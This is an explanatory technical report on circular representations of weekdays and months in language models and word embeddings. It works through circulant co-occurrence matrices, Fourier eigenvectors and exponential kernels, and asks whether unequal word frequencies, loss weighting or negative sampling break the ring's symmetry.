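# How uneven word frequencies distort circular features in language models

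## What is a circular feature, and what counts as a deviation from the ideal circle?

A circular feature is a set of representations inside a language model that lie in order around a closed loop in a low-dimensional subspace. The days of the week are the standard example. The model represents each day's name as a long list of numbers, and when researchers project those lists onto a suitable plane, the days form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a similar ring. These rings develop as the model trains on text, without anyone designing them.

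*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the rings to a symmetry in how often words appear near one another. An exact symmetry would give an exact circle. But the rings in real models are somewhat lopsided, and real text uses some day names, and some month names, more often than others. A word's unigram frequency, meaning how often it occurs regardless of context, may therefore push its point out of place. To test this, we need to define "out of place", which takes some vocabulary.

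A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding. In older systems such as word2vec, each word has one fixed embedding. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a stack of layers then adds to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. This total depends on context, so the vector for "Monday" varies by sentence and layer. Researchers often average over many sentences to get one point for each day of the week.

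Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, in descending order, so the first two or three give a good two- or three-dimensional picture of it. The Gram matrix of a set of vectors is the table of inner products between all pairs. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The Gram matrix determines the shape of the set up to rotation and reflection, so any claim about the shape of a ring can be restated as a claim about these inner products.

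### How the rings came to light

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, presented at ICLR 2025, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption that each concept in a model corresponds to a single direction, with more or less of the concept along it. A ring doesn't fit this assumption because it needs two dimensions together. They counted a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional only if no rotation could split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

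They searched with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For a ring, the dictionary tends to fill up with many similar directions spread around it. Two directions would be enough to rebuild the ring, but both would have to be active for nearly every point, which the training penalty discourages. Grouping similar directions together therefore recovers the ring as one cluster.

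Engels and colleagues sorted roughly 25,000 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by eye. They also sorted 65,536 directions from layer 8 of Mistral 7B into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000. They found rings for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for the days and the months in Mistral. Mistral's ring of days also had a "weekend" point between Saturday and Sunday, and its ring of months had "winter" between December and January. Few other clusters looked interpretable, and the researchers say they do not know why. The evidence for the GPT-2 rings does not rest on visual inspection alone, because they also ranked high on the researchers' numerical score for irreducibility. Of the 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

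The rings usually appeared on the second and third principal components. The first component was an "intensity" direction, which shows up as radius in the two-dimensional plots. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone than to a circle.

Seeing a ring in a plot of a model's activations does not establish that the model uses it. To test this, researchers gave three models short calendar sums, such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circular geometry without being able to do the sums. For the two stronger models, the researchers fitted a linear map, called a "circular probe", from the top five principal components at the day's token to points on a perfect unit circle. They then moved the vector's position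 on that circle from one day to another and replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all prompts. If the ring carried the identity of the day, the answer should change accordingly, and it did. In early layers, the edit shifted the model's preference between the two answers almost as far as replacing the entire layer with one from a prompt about the other day.

In layer 8 of Mistral, edits in the plane that the autoencoder found also moved the answer scores, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the task. In layer 5, Engels and colleagues also tested positions off the circle, at a hundred angles and radii from 0 to 2, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

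These results are only limited evidence that the ring is round. The probe was fitted to an ideal circle, and a linear map with five inputs has considerable freedom to correct a squashed or uneven ring. The interventions show that a ring exists and has a causal effect, but they do not measure its shape. If the angle encodes the day, uneven spacing should affect a model's behaviour more than uneven radii, but that is a guess from one layer of one model.

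*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) is one of two later papers that narrowed the original claims. It recovered the rings in Llama-3.1-8B at the token that names the day or month. But the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18, and the researchers could not reliably find a ring for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. So the ring represents the month named in the question but does not seem to perform the addition, and a lopsided ring need not cause errors in calendar arithmetic.

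Researchers also disagree about whether the ring represents continuous time. Engels and colleagues saw that phrases such as "very late on Monday" land slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that it does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the days are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that clock times shifted a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much. Steering the point along the ring also hardly changed the hour the model predicted. On either view, the seven days have ordered positions on the circle, which can be evenly or unevenly spaced.

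### The ideal circle in numbers

Statistics have cyclic-shift symmetry if moving every item one step around the cycle leaves them unchanged. If we replace Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday and so on, every number in the table stays the same. The entry for two days can then depend only on how many steps apart they are, and the function that gives the entry from this distance is called the kernel. An invented example is a kernel of 1.0 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 at two steps and 0.2 at three. On an open line, such as historical years, the corresponding property is translation symmetry.

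| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tue | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Thu | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fri | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sat | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

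Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. The pattern reduces the number of free entries in a symmetric table from 28 to four for the seven days, and from 78 to seven for the twelve months.

The ring's shape comes from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a pattern of seven numbers, one per day, that multiplying by the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves that repeat a whole number of times over the week. If the table is the Gram matrix of the seven vectors, PCA gives each day one coordinate per mode, equal to the wave's height at that day times the square root of the eigenvalue. The invented table has an eigenvalue of 3.20 for the constant pattern, which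 disappears when PCA subtracts the mean. The other eigenvalues are 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20, each occurring twice.

The doubling follows from the symmetry. Shifting a sine wave by one day gives a blend of that sine and the cosine with the same number of repeats. Because the shift does not change the table, the blend must have the same eigenvalue as the sine, which is possible only if the cosine has it too. Equal eigenvalues also make the circle round, because they stretch both axes by the same factor. In the example, every day is 0.60 from the centre, and neighbouring days are 51.43 degrees apart.

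Exact symmetry therefore requires equal radii, equal angles between neighbours (360/7 ≈ 51.43 degrees for days, 30 degrees for months) and equal eigenvalues within each sine and cosine pair. Because twelve is even, the months also have one unpaired mode, which alternates between plus and minus from one month to the next.

A ring can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an equilateral triangle and a square are drawn inside the same circle so that they share no corner. The seven corners have equal radii and spread equally in every direction, so the two eigenvalues are equal, but the gaps between neighbouring corners are uneven. The average gap can't show this, because the gaps around a full turn always add up to 360 degrees. The test must instead measure how much the gaps vary. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B.

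A plot can also show a distortion that the representations do not have if its plane is tilted relative to the plane of the ring. A round plate looks oval at a slant for the same reason. A tilt of 20 degrees shortens one axis by 6 percent.

### Why the saddle is not a deviation

In three dimensions, the ring of months rises and falls twice per turn, like the edge of a saddle. Karkada and colleagues caption their picture of it "Calendar Pringles". The symmetry permits this shape, so it isn't a failure of the circle. When a kernel falls off smoothly with distance, its strongest pair of modes oscillates once per cycle and the next pair oscillates twice. The third principal component belongs to that second pair, so plotting it as height above the circle gives two crests per turn, which form a saddle.

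The three-dimensional picture is misleading because it shows the third component without the fourth, which has the same eigenvalue. Some items sit high and some low, so their distances from the centre differ in three dimensions, but adding the fourth component makes them equal. In the invented week, every day lies 0.36 from the centre in the plane of components three and four, and 0.74 from it across all six components. Which days sit on the crests is also arbitrary, since any rotation within that plane describes the data equally well. An actual break in the symmetry could also appear here, as a difference between the third and fourth eigenvalues.

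### Two ways to lose a symmetry

Physicists distinguish explicit from spontaneous symmetry breaking, and *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) applies the distinction in machine learning. Symmetry breaking is explicit when the governing equations are asymmetric, and spontaneous when a symmetric system settles into a less symmetric state without outside influence.

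For a language model, the training data and the training objective take the place of the governing equations. Explicit symmetry breaking means that one of them contains an asymmetric term. Suppose Saturday and Sunday appear together unusually often, so their shared entry in the table rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The table is then no longer circulant. The two eigenvalues of 1.25 split into about 1.35 and 1.24, and the circle becomes nearly an ellipse, 4 to 5 percent longer along the axis that points to the middle of the weekend. Karkada and colleagues report a real case in year embeddings, which form an open curve. The curve has kinks at the dates of the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

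Spontaneous symmetry breaking can happen without any asymmetry in the text. If the embeddings for the original table have room for only four modes, the constant and the once-a-week pair take up three. The fourth is some blend of the twice-a-week sine and cosine, and nothing in the data favours one blend over another. Training settles on one, perhaps determined by the random starting values, and the days are then no longer interchangeable in the embeddings, although they are in the table.

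Retraining a model from different random initializations should help distinguish explicit from spontaneous symmetry breaking. A distortion caused by an asymmetry in the corpus should look the same in every model trained on that corpus, while a spontaneous distortion should change direction with the random initialization. Word frequency is a property of the corpus, so any symmetry breaking it causes is explicit.

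Word frequency could change the radii, putting common words further from the centre than rare ones, or nearer to it. It could make the spacing uneven, with neighbours crowded on one side of the ring and spread out on the other. The vectors could also contain a frequency direction, along which a word's position tracks the logarithm of its frequency. If that direction is perpendicular to the plane of the ring, it moves common words above rare ones but leaves the circle round. If it lies partly in the plane, it also shifts points within the plane, which distorts both radii and angles.

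A frequency direction is easy to find even when frequency has no effect. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, where some direction will reproduce any list of seven numbers exactly, including log frequencies. A direction fitted to the days alone is therefore no evidence of a frequency effect. To count as evidence, it must be fitted to other words or account for a sizeable share of the spread among the days. Engels and colleagues do not relate the "intensity" axis in GPT-2 to word frequency, so it does not qualify as it stands. Radii and gaps are harder to fit by accident, but the days provide only seven of each, and Saturday and Sunday differ from weekdays in many ways besides word frequency.

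## Why do word statistics produce a circle?

To see how unequal word frequencies distort a ring, we first need to calculate how the ring arises. Karkada and colleagues do this for word embedding models in the style of word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models are much simpler than transformers, so we can calculate their trained vectors directly from the counts and trace how a symmetry in the text leads to the shape of the ring.

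### From counts to vectors

P_ij is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. Summing P_ij over every word j gives P_i, the probability of word i. Karkada and colleagues count pairs in English Wikipedia, restricted to its 25,000 most common words, which leaves 2.72 billion tokens. Two words count as nearby if they are at most 16 places apart. A pair's weight falls steadily from 16 for adjacent words to 1 for words 16 places apart.

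If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix, written M*, holds the departure from that baseline, divided by the average of the two quantities. Its entry for words i and j is

(P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

M* is close to the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of the ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j). For two words that co-occur twice as often as chance, the entry of M* is 0.67 and the PMI is 0.69. At ten times chance, the values are 1.64 and 2.30. In general, if x is the entry of M*, then PMI = x + x³/12 + x⁵/80 + .... The series has no squared term, so the two differ noticeably only for pairs far from chance. M* is also easier to fit by least squares because it stays between −2 and 2, whereas the PMI of a pair that never co-occurs is minus infinity.

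Karkada and colleagues build on a 2025 result that training word2vec approximately amounts to finding the vectors whose inner products match the entries of M* with the smallest total squared error. The best solution comes from the eigenvectors of M*. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word in the vocabulary, and a word's coordinate along that direction is its number times the square root of the eigenvalue. The square root appears because an inner product multiplies two words' coordinates, and the two square roots multiply to give the eigenvalue. If the vectors have only d coordinates, keeping the d largest eigenvalues gives the smallest error.

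If the word vectors have enough dimensions, their inner products reproduce M* exactly. The inner product of the vectors for March and June then equals their entry in M*, regardless of the other 24,998 words. The 12-by-12 block of M* for the months is therefore the Gram matrix of the month vectors, and it alone determines the shape of the ring.

Real embeddings fall short of this in two ways. They usually have hundreds of dimensions, far fewer than the number of words in the vocabulary. Their Gram matrix also cannot have negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Word2vec handles the second problem by giving each word two vectors, one for when it is the centre of the window and one for when it is part of the context. Under the training setup that Karkada and colleagues analyse, the Gram matrix of the centre vectors equals M* with its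 negative eigenvalues made positive. They show that the derivation still works if this modified matrix has the symmetry.

However, the flip depends on the whole vocabulary, so the counts for the months alone no longer determine the months' Gram matrix. Karkada and colleagues fit their predictions to the unflipped M* for convenience, and they say this is why the predictions usually miss the overall size of a ring, though not the relative sizes of its components. A prediction of the ring's distortion from month counts alone would have the same problem.

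### From a symmetric table to a circle

The central assumption is that any two months i and j satisfy

P_ij = P_i P_j × (a function of the distance between i and j)

The months may differ in frequency, but the factor by which two of them co-occur more or less than chance must depend only on their distance, which is the number of steps between them around the calendar by the shorter route. Dividing their co-occurrence probability by P_i P_j cancels the unigram frequencies, so each entry of M* is given by a kernel that depends only on distance. The block for the months is therefore circulant.

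Karkada and colleagues explain this property with a simple model in which every passage has a time of year. Each word is most common near its own date, as "ski" is more common around December than August. They write the probability of word i at time t as P_i [1 + g(t − t_i)], where t_i is the word's date and g is a symmetric bump that averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives exactly the assumed form. The distance factor measures how much the two words' bumps overlap. Because many words besides the months are seasonal, the same model can explain why the circle survives when the researchers delete the co-occurrences between months. But the derivation requires every word's bump to have the same shape. If writers used "December" mostly in passages about Christmas and "October" in passages from all over the autumn,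 the symmetry would fail even if both words were equally common.

To see why a circulant table gives sines and cosines, number the months from 1 to 12 and take a wave that repeats n times a year, with height cos(kj) at month j, where k = 2πn/12. Multiplying the table by this wave means replacing the height at month j with a weighted sum of the heights at all months, using row j of the table as the weights. Now pair the month r steps after j with the month r steps before it. Both have the same weight, C(r), because both are r steps away. Their heights are cos(kj + kr) and cos(kj − kr), which add up to 2 cos(kr) cos(kj). So every pair contributes the original height at j, multiplied by a number that is the same for every j. The whole wave therefore keeps its shape, and the table only rescales it by

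λ_n = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(k) + 2C(2) cos(2k) + …

For seven days, k is 2πn/7 and the sum stops at C(3). For twelve months, it stops at C(6), which counts only once because each month has only one month opposite it. In the invented week from the previous section, λ_1 is 1 + 1.2 cos(51.43°) + 0.6 cos(102.86°) + 0.4 cos(154.29°), which gives the eigenvalue of 1.25.

The same pairing works for a sine, with the same λ_n. With L items in the cycle, item j has the coordinates √(2λ_n/L) cos(kj) and √(2λ_n/L) sin(kj), which place it on a circle of radius √(2λ_n/L). For n = 1, the months go around the circle once. For n = 2, they go around twice, so January and July land on the same point. A month's full position combines five such circles and the unpaired mode.

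If the entry for the month r steps ahead differed from the entry for the month r steps behind, the two heights in the derivation would no longer add up to a multiple of the original wave, and the table would mix waves of different frequencies. Subtracting the mean would add to this mixing. In a circulant table, centring removes only the constant pattern, because that pattern is itself an eigenvector. In an uneven table, it generally is not, so centring alters the other modes too.

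A visible ring requires both symmetry and a kernel that declines with distance, which gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue. If every pair of different days had the same entry, say 0.3, the table would still be circulant, but its six non-constant eigenvalues would all be equal, and the seven days would all be equally far from one another. No plane would stand out, so nothing would lead PCA to show the days in calendar order.

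### The exponential kernel

Karkada and colleagues find that the co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, and an exponential kernel allows an explicit formula for the circles. They represent the cycle as a line from −1 to 1 with its ends joined, so the year has length 2 and a month has length 1/6. The kernel is exp(−distance/s), summed over all the repeats of the cycle, because a January mentioned near April may be the one before it or the one after. The parameter s sets how quickly the association fades. Before counting the repeats, the association at distance s is about 37 percent of its value at distance zero.

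When there are many items on the cycle, the amplitude a_n of the nth pair of waves satisfies

a_n² = 2s / (1 + s² k_n²), with k_n = πn

Each circle's radius is proportional to its amplitude. If s = 0.5, the association fades to 37 percent over three months, and 2s = 1 and s² = 0.25. For the first circle, k_1² = 9.87, so a_1² = 1/3.47 = 0.288 and a_1 = 0.537. For the second, k_2² = 39.48, so a_2² = 1/10.87 = 0.092 and a_2 = 0.303. The first circle's radius is therefore about 1.77 times the second's.

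Twelve months, let alone seven days, are not many items. The exact result for L items replaces the formula with one in which a_n² is proportional to

(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πn/L) + q²), with q = exp(−2/(sL))

Here q is the factor by which the association weakens with each step. The table gives the ratio of the first circle's radius to the second's, calculated from the two formulas. With s = 0.5, the ratio drops from 1.77 to 1.71 for months and 1.60 for days.

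| s | Many items | Twelve months | Seven days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.74 |

Under an exponential kernel, the second circle always has at least half the radius of the first, however slowly the association fades. This is why the saddle is so easy to see in three dimensions. For months with s = 0.5, the first circle accounts for 56 percent of the total spread and the second for 19 percent. A flat plot of the ring shows only the first circle, so it leaves out 44 percent of the spread even when the symmetry is perfect. The ratio between the two radii depends on the kernel, so it can't be used to test the symmetry.

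The diagonal of the real table, which holds each month's co-occurrence with itself, does not follow the exponential curve. If all twelve diagonal entries are off by the same amount, the table keeps its symmetry. The shift adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, so each circle stays round and the circles keep their order, although their relative sizes change.

An open line, such as a sequence of years, doesn't wrap around, so its two ends matter. With many items, the amplitudes follow the same formula, but the values of k_n change and the waves no longer complete a whole number of turns. For s = 0.5, the strongest wave completes about 0.73 of a turn from one end of the line to the other. The result is an open curve with bends, and the number line should have the same kind of geometry.

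### Symmetries other than a cycle

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the result from cycles to any finite group. A group is a set of moves that can be combined and undone, like the twelve shifts of the calendar. If every move leaves M* unchanged, and exactly one move takes any given word to any other, then the coordinates of the word vectors are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the moves combine, and all other such sets can be built from them. For shifts around a cycle, they are single complex numbers, whose real and imaginary parts are the cosines and sines above, but for other groups they can be larger matrices. Storan and colleagues also give a version for compact groups, including continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere.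 Their main new test uses the 24 major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales, where the moves are transposing a chord and inverting it. Replacing the entries of M* that this symmetry would make equal with their average reproduces most of the table (R² = 0.82), and the chords' leading plane shows the circle of fifths. As in the cyclic case, only M* needs the symmetry, not the raw counts, so the words need not be equally common. The theorems apply to trained word embeddings, and the researchers acknowledge that extending them to the activations of language models rests on observation.

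### The same symmetry in next-token prediction

A language model trains on next-token prediction rather than on M*. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) derives a counterpart of the circle for this task. At its last layer, a model has one vector for the context so far and one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its output vector and the context vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

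Analysing a whole transformer this way is not feasible, so Du and colleagues remove the layers below the last one. They let the context vectors take any values within a limit on their total squared length, and put a similar limit on the output vectors. They also restrict the vocabulary to a small set, such as the seven days of the week. In one of their examples, the prompt is "A project starts on Monday and finishes on", and the next word might be Tuesday with probability 50 percent, Wednesday with 30 percent and Thursday with 20 percent. If the project starts on Tuesday, the same probabilities apply one day later, and so on through the week. For such targets, Du and colleagues prove that every optimal solution has a circulant table of logits and circulant Gram matrices for both the seven output vectors and the seven context vectors.

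The proof starts with any candidate solution and its seven-by-seven table of logits. It shifts the scores for each context back so that all seven lists refer to a project that starts on Monday, then averages the lists. Copies of the average, shifted forward again, fill a new table, which is circulant by construction. The training loss is convex, so the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses, and the new table predicts at least as well as the old one. The new table also does not require longer vectors, because the minimum length needed to produce a table depends on the sum of its singular values, and averaging cannot increase that sum. An asymmetric table could still tie with the symmetric one if it differed only by adding a constant to all seven scores in some context, since this changes no probability. But the constant requires extra vector length without improving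 predictions, and Du and colleagues use this to rule out such a table.

As with M*, a circulant Gram matrix permits a ring but does not guarantee one. The circle comes from contexts in which several nearby days are plausible. In the project example, the table of target probabilities has a once-a-week component of size 0.77, while the components that repeat two and three times a week have sizes 0.33 and 0.36. If the limits on length are very tight, the optimum uses only the largest component, and the days lie on a single circle. A prompt like "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is" has only one correct answer, so all the components have the same size. A model trained on such prompts alone would place the seven days at equal distances from one another.

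The proof's assumptions matter more for this report's question than the proof itself, because together they exclude unequal frequency. Each context has one target distribution, and the seven targets are exact shifts of one another. The probabilities of Tuesday across all seven contexts therefore sum to 1, as do those of every other day, so all days are equally common as answers. Karkada and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which lets months differ in frequency as long as the distance factor is symmetric.

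The theorem also assumes that all contexts are equally common. In ordinary training, a context that occurs a thousand times contributes a thousand times to the loss, but Du and colleagues drop these weights. They note that weighted versions fit into an extension of the theorem that covers several families of contexts, each with its own target distribution. The Gram matrix of the output vectors remains circulant under this extension, provided each family contains all seven shifts equally often. For example, sentences about when projects finish can outnumber sentences about when shops open, but within each family, Monday must appear in as many sentences as Tuesday.

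Du and colleagues also set the output bias to zero. This bias is a fixed amount that a model adds to a token's score in every context, so it would be the natural way to represent that one day is more common than another. Removing it makes no difference when the targets are perfectly symmetric, because no day needs a higher score overall. But if the targets are unequal, a model without a bias would have to represent the difference in the vectors themselves, which could distort the ring.

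The vectors must also have at least as many dimensions as the set has words, which is easy to satisfy for seven days or twelve months. One limit applies to the total squared length of the output vectors and another to that of the context vectors, so both apply equally to all days. Every optimum must reach both limits.

Du and colleagues' theorem describes the optimum for exactly shifted targets. It does not bound how far the optimum moves if the targets are slightly uneven, a problem they leave for future work. They measure how far the weekday Gram matrices of three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and RWKV7-7.2B, are from the nearest circulant matrix, but without such a bound they cannot say how much asymmetry in the text that distance implies. The theorem also covers only the last layer, whereas Engels and colleagues found their rings in earlier layers.

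## Do unequal word frequencies break the symmetry on their own?

Unequal word frequencies do not, on their own, break the symmetry of the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*. If any two months i and j co-occur with probability P_i P_j times a function of the distance between them, where P_i and P_j are their frequencies, then normalisation cancels P_i and P_j. A corpus that mentions December twice as often as any other month can therefore still have an exactly circulant M*, and the months can still form an exact circle. Frequency can affect the trained vectors only when combined with another factor, such as a training loss that gives more weight to common words or a corpus that is too small.

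### One month twice as frequent

Suppose December makes up 0.06 percent of a text and every other month 0.03 percent. Suppose also that neighbouring months co-occur five times as often as chance would predict, and that each month co-occurs with itself eight times as often. Per 100 million pairs of nearby words, this gives:

| Pair | Expected by chance | Observed | Ratio | Entry of M* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
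| January and February | 9 | 45 | 5 | 1.33 |
| December and January | 18 | 90 | 5 | 1.33 |
| January and January | 9 | 72 | 8 | 1.56 |
| December and December | 36 | 288 | 8 | 1.56 |

The observed counts are not circulant, since December's are two or four times as high as January's. But the counts expected by chance are higher by the same factor, so the corresponding entries of M* are equal.

Likewise, if we blank out half of the mentions of December at random, its observed and expected co-occurrences with every other month both halve. M* stays the same, so the change in frequency does not break the symmetry on its own.

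The effect of a higher frequency depends on how the word became more common, though. Suppose all the months start at 0.03 percent, and someone adds articles that mention December but no other month until December's frequency has doubled. The number of co-occurrences with January expected by chance rises from 9 to 18, but the observed number stays at 45. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences drops from 5 to 2.5, and the entry of M* drops from 1.33 to 0.86. December is again twice as common as the other months, but this time the symmetry is broken because the new mentions occur in different contexts from the old ones. A correlation between frequency and distortion in a real corpus is therefore not enough to establish whether frequency is the cause.

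The cancellation seems to work approximately in real text, since the exponential kernel that Karkada and colleagues fitted to Wikipedia describes the months well even though some are more common than others. Their plot pools all twelve months, however, so it shows how much the entries of M* vary at each distance but not whether the months that deviate most are also the most or least frequent.

### A loss that puts more weight on common words

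Word2vec trains on pairs of words drawn from the text, so common words contribute more to its loss than rare ones. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small inner products. Up to a constant, the approximate loss is

¼ Σ G_ij (w_i·w_j − M*_ij)², with G_ij = Ψ⁺_ij P_ij + Ψ⁻_ij P_i P_j

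Here w_i is the vector for word i, and the sum runs over all pairs of words. The factors Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ stand for training settings that raise or lower the weight of a pair. If both equal 1 and the co-occurrences have the symmetry, G_ij is P_i P_j times a function of distance. In the example, December's pairs with other months get twice the usual weight, and its pair with itself gets four times.

Word frequency affects the weights but not the target, M*. If the vectors have enough dimensions to match every entry of M*, the weights make no difference because every error is zero. With too few dimensions, some error is unavoidable, and training puts more of it on rare words.

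In the 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues give the exact solution for weights of the form G_ij = g_i g_j. They multiply row i and column i of M* by the square root of g_i, keep the d largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and then undo the multiplication. Real weights should be close to this form, with g_i proportional to P_i, if most pairs of words co-occur about as often as they would by chance. For general weights, nobody knows which vectors training finds. Weighted factorisation is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist.

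In a cycle of four seasons, let the entries of M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposite seasons. With four dimensions, the vectors reproduce M* exactly and every season is a distance of 1 from its neighbours. With three dimensions and equal weights, all four of these distances shrink to 0.894. If g is twice as large for winter as for the other seasons, winter is 0.931 from its neighbours, but summer is only 0.853 from them. Winter's distances are now closer to the correct value than with equal weights, and summer's are further from it. The difference comes entirely from the one discarded eigenvalue, which is 0.2 with equal weights, so the effect should be small when the discarded eigenvalues are small.

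Word2vec has a feature that is meant to reduce the influence of common words, called subsampling. It keeps each occurrence of word i with probability

min(1, 0.001/P_i + √(0.001/P_i))

Subsampling reduces the frequencies of words like "the", but it always keeps words that make up less than about 0.26 percent of the corpus. Months at 0.03 and 0.06 percent are well below that threshold, so subsampling would leave December's extra weight relative to January unchanged.

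In their main theory, Karkada and colleagues choose Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ so that G is the same for every pair, which removes frequency from the weights. They argue that word2vec's usual settings have roughly the same effect, and they tested the simplification on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Word2vec with its usual settings solved 68.0 percent of a standard set of word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", compared with 65.1 percent for the simplified model and 66.3 percent for direct factorisation of M*. Word2vec and the simplified model also had similar leading directions.

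In 2014, Levy and Goldberg found in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec did better on analogies than direct factorisation of a PMI matrix, and they suggested that the weights were responsible. In the 2025 comparison, factorising PMI with its negative entries set to zero scored 50.6 percent, 17.4 points below word2vec. Factorising M* instead, without any weights, closed 15.7 points of that gap. The choice of matrix therefore seems to matter much more for analogies than the weights do. But an analogy counts as correct if the right word is nearest, so a shift of a few percent in December's position would hardly affect the score. Neither comparison measured the radii or the spacing of a ring.

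GloVe, another word embedding method from 2014, fits the logarithm of each co-occurrence count. It also gives each word a bias, an adjustable number added to all its inner products, which can absorb the word's log frequency. Each pair's weight in the fit is (count/100)^0.75 for counts up to 100, and 1 for anything higher. In a corpus the size of Wikipedia, the counts for pairs of months should be far above 100, so all these pairs get the same weight. The weights could therefore affect the months only through their pairs with rare words, where a common month is more likely than a rare one to reach a count of 100. This effect is inferred from the formula, not measured.

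Weights can also change the order in which a model learns. With equal weights, the spread along each eigenvector of M* grows from a small starting value s² to its final value λ in a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²). A ring's sine and cosine have the same λ, so they grow together, and the ring is approximately round even if training stops early. Weights that depend on frequency would generally make the two waves grow at different rates, so one axis of the ring would appear before the other. In simulations of next-token prediction, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) made all the components develop at the same time by adding suitable weights to a squared-error loss. Those weights were chosen deliberately, so the result does not show what natural word frequencies would do.

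### Negative sampling

Word2vec learns to distinguish real pairs of nearby words from random pairs, which are called negative samples. If it chose the random partner j with probability P_j, the best inner products would equal PMI minus a constant, as Levy and Goldberg showed. But in practice word2vec chooses j with probability proportional to P_j^0.75, which makes common words less frequent among the random pairs than in the text. The ratio it learns is then P_ij / (P_i P_j^0.75), and the best inner product is

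PMI_ij + 0.25 log P_j + a constant

So a quarter of the log frequency remains. With an exponent of 1, this extra term would be zero. If December is twice as common as January, all its inner products as a context word gain 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.17 relative to January's. Levy and Goldberg also analysed noise-contrastive estimation, a related method, and found that it factorises the log probability of a word given its context, again up to a constant. This equals PMI plus the word's full log frequency, so December gains 0.69 relative to January.

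This looks like a clear break in the symmetry, but it need not change the shape of the ring. Suppose each word has only one vector, which serves both as centre word and as context word. The extra term then has to be the same for i and j as for j and i, and it is approximately s_i + s_j, where s_i is an eighth of word i's log frequency. The squared distance between two vectors is

|w_i − w_j|² = w_i·w_i + w_j·w_j − 2 w_i·w_j

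The first two inner products gain 2s_i and 2s_j, and the last term loses 2(s_i + s_j). These changes cancel, so all the distances stay the same and the ring keeps its shape. The whole ring moves relative to the origin, which changes the length of each vector. PCA would not show this shift because it subtracts the mean first, but cosine similarity would be affected because it rescales every vector to the same length.

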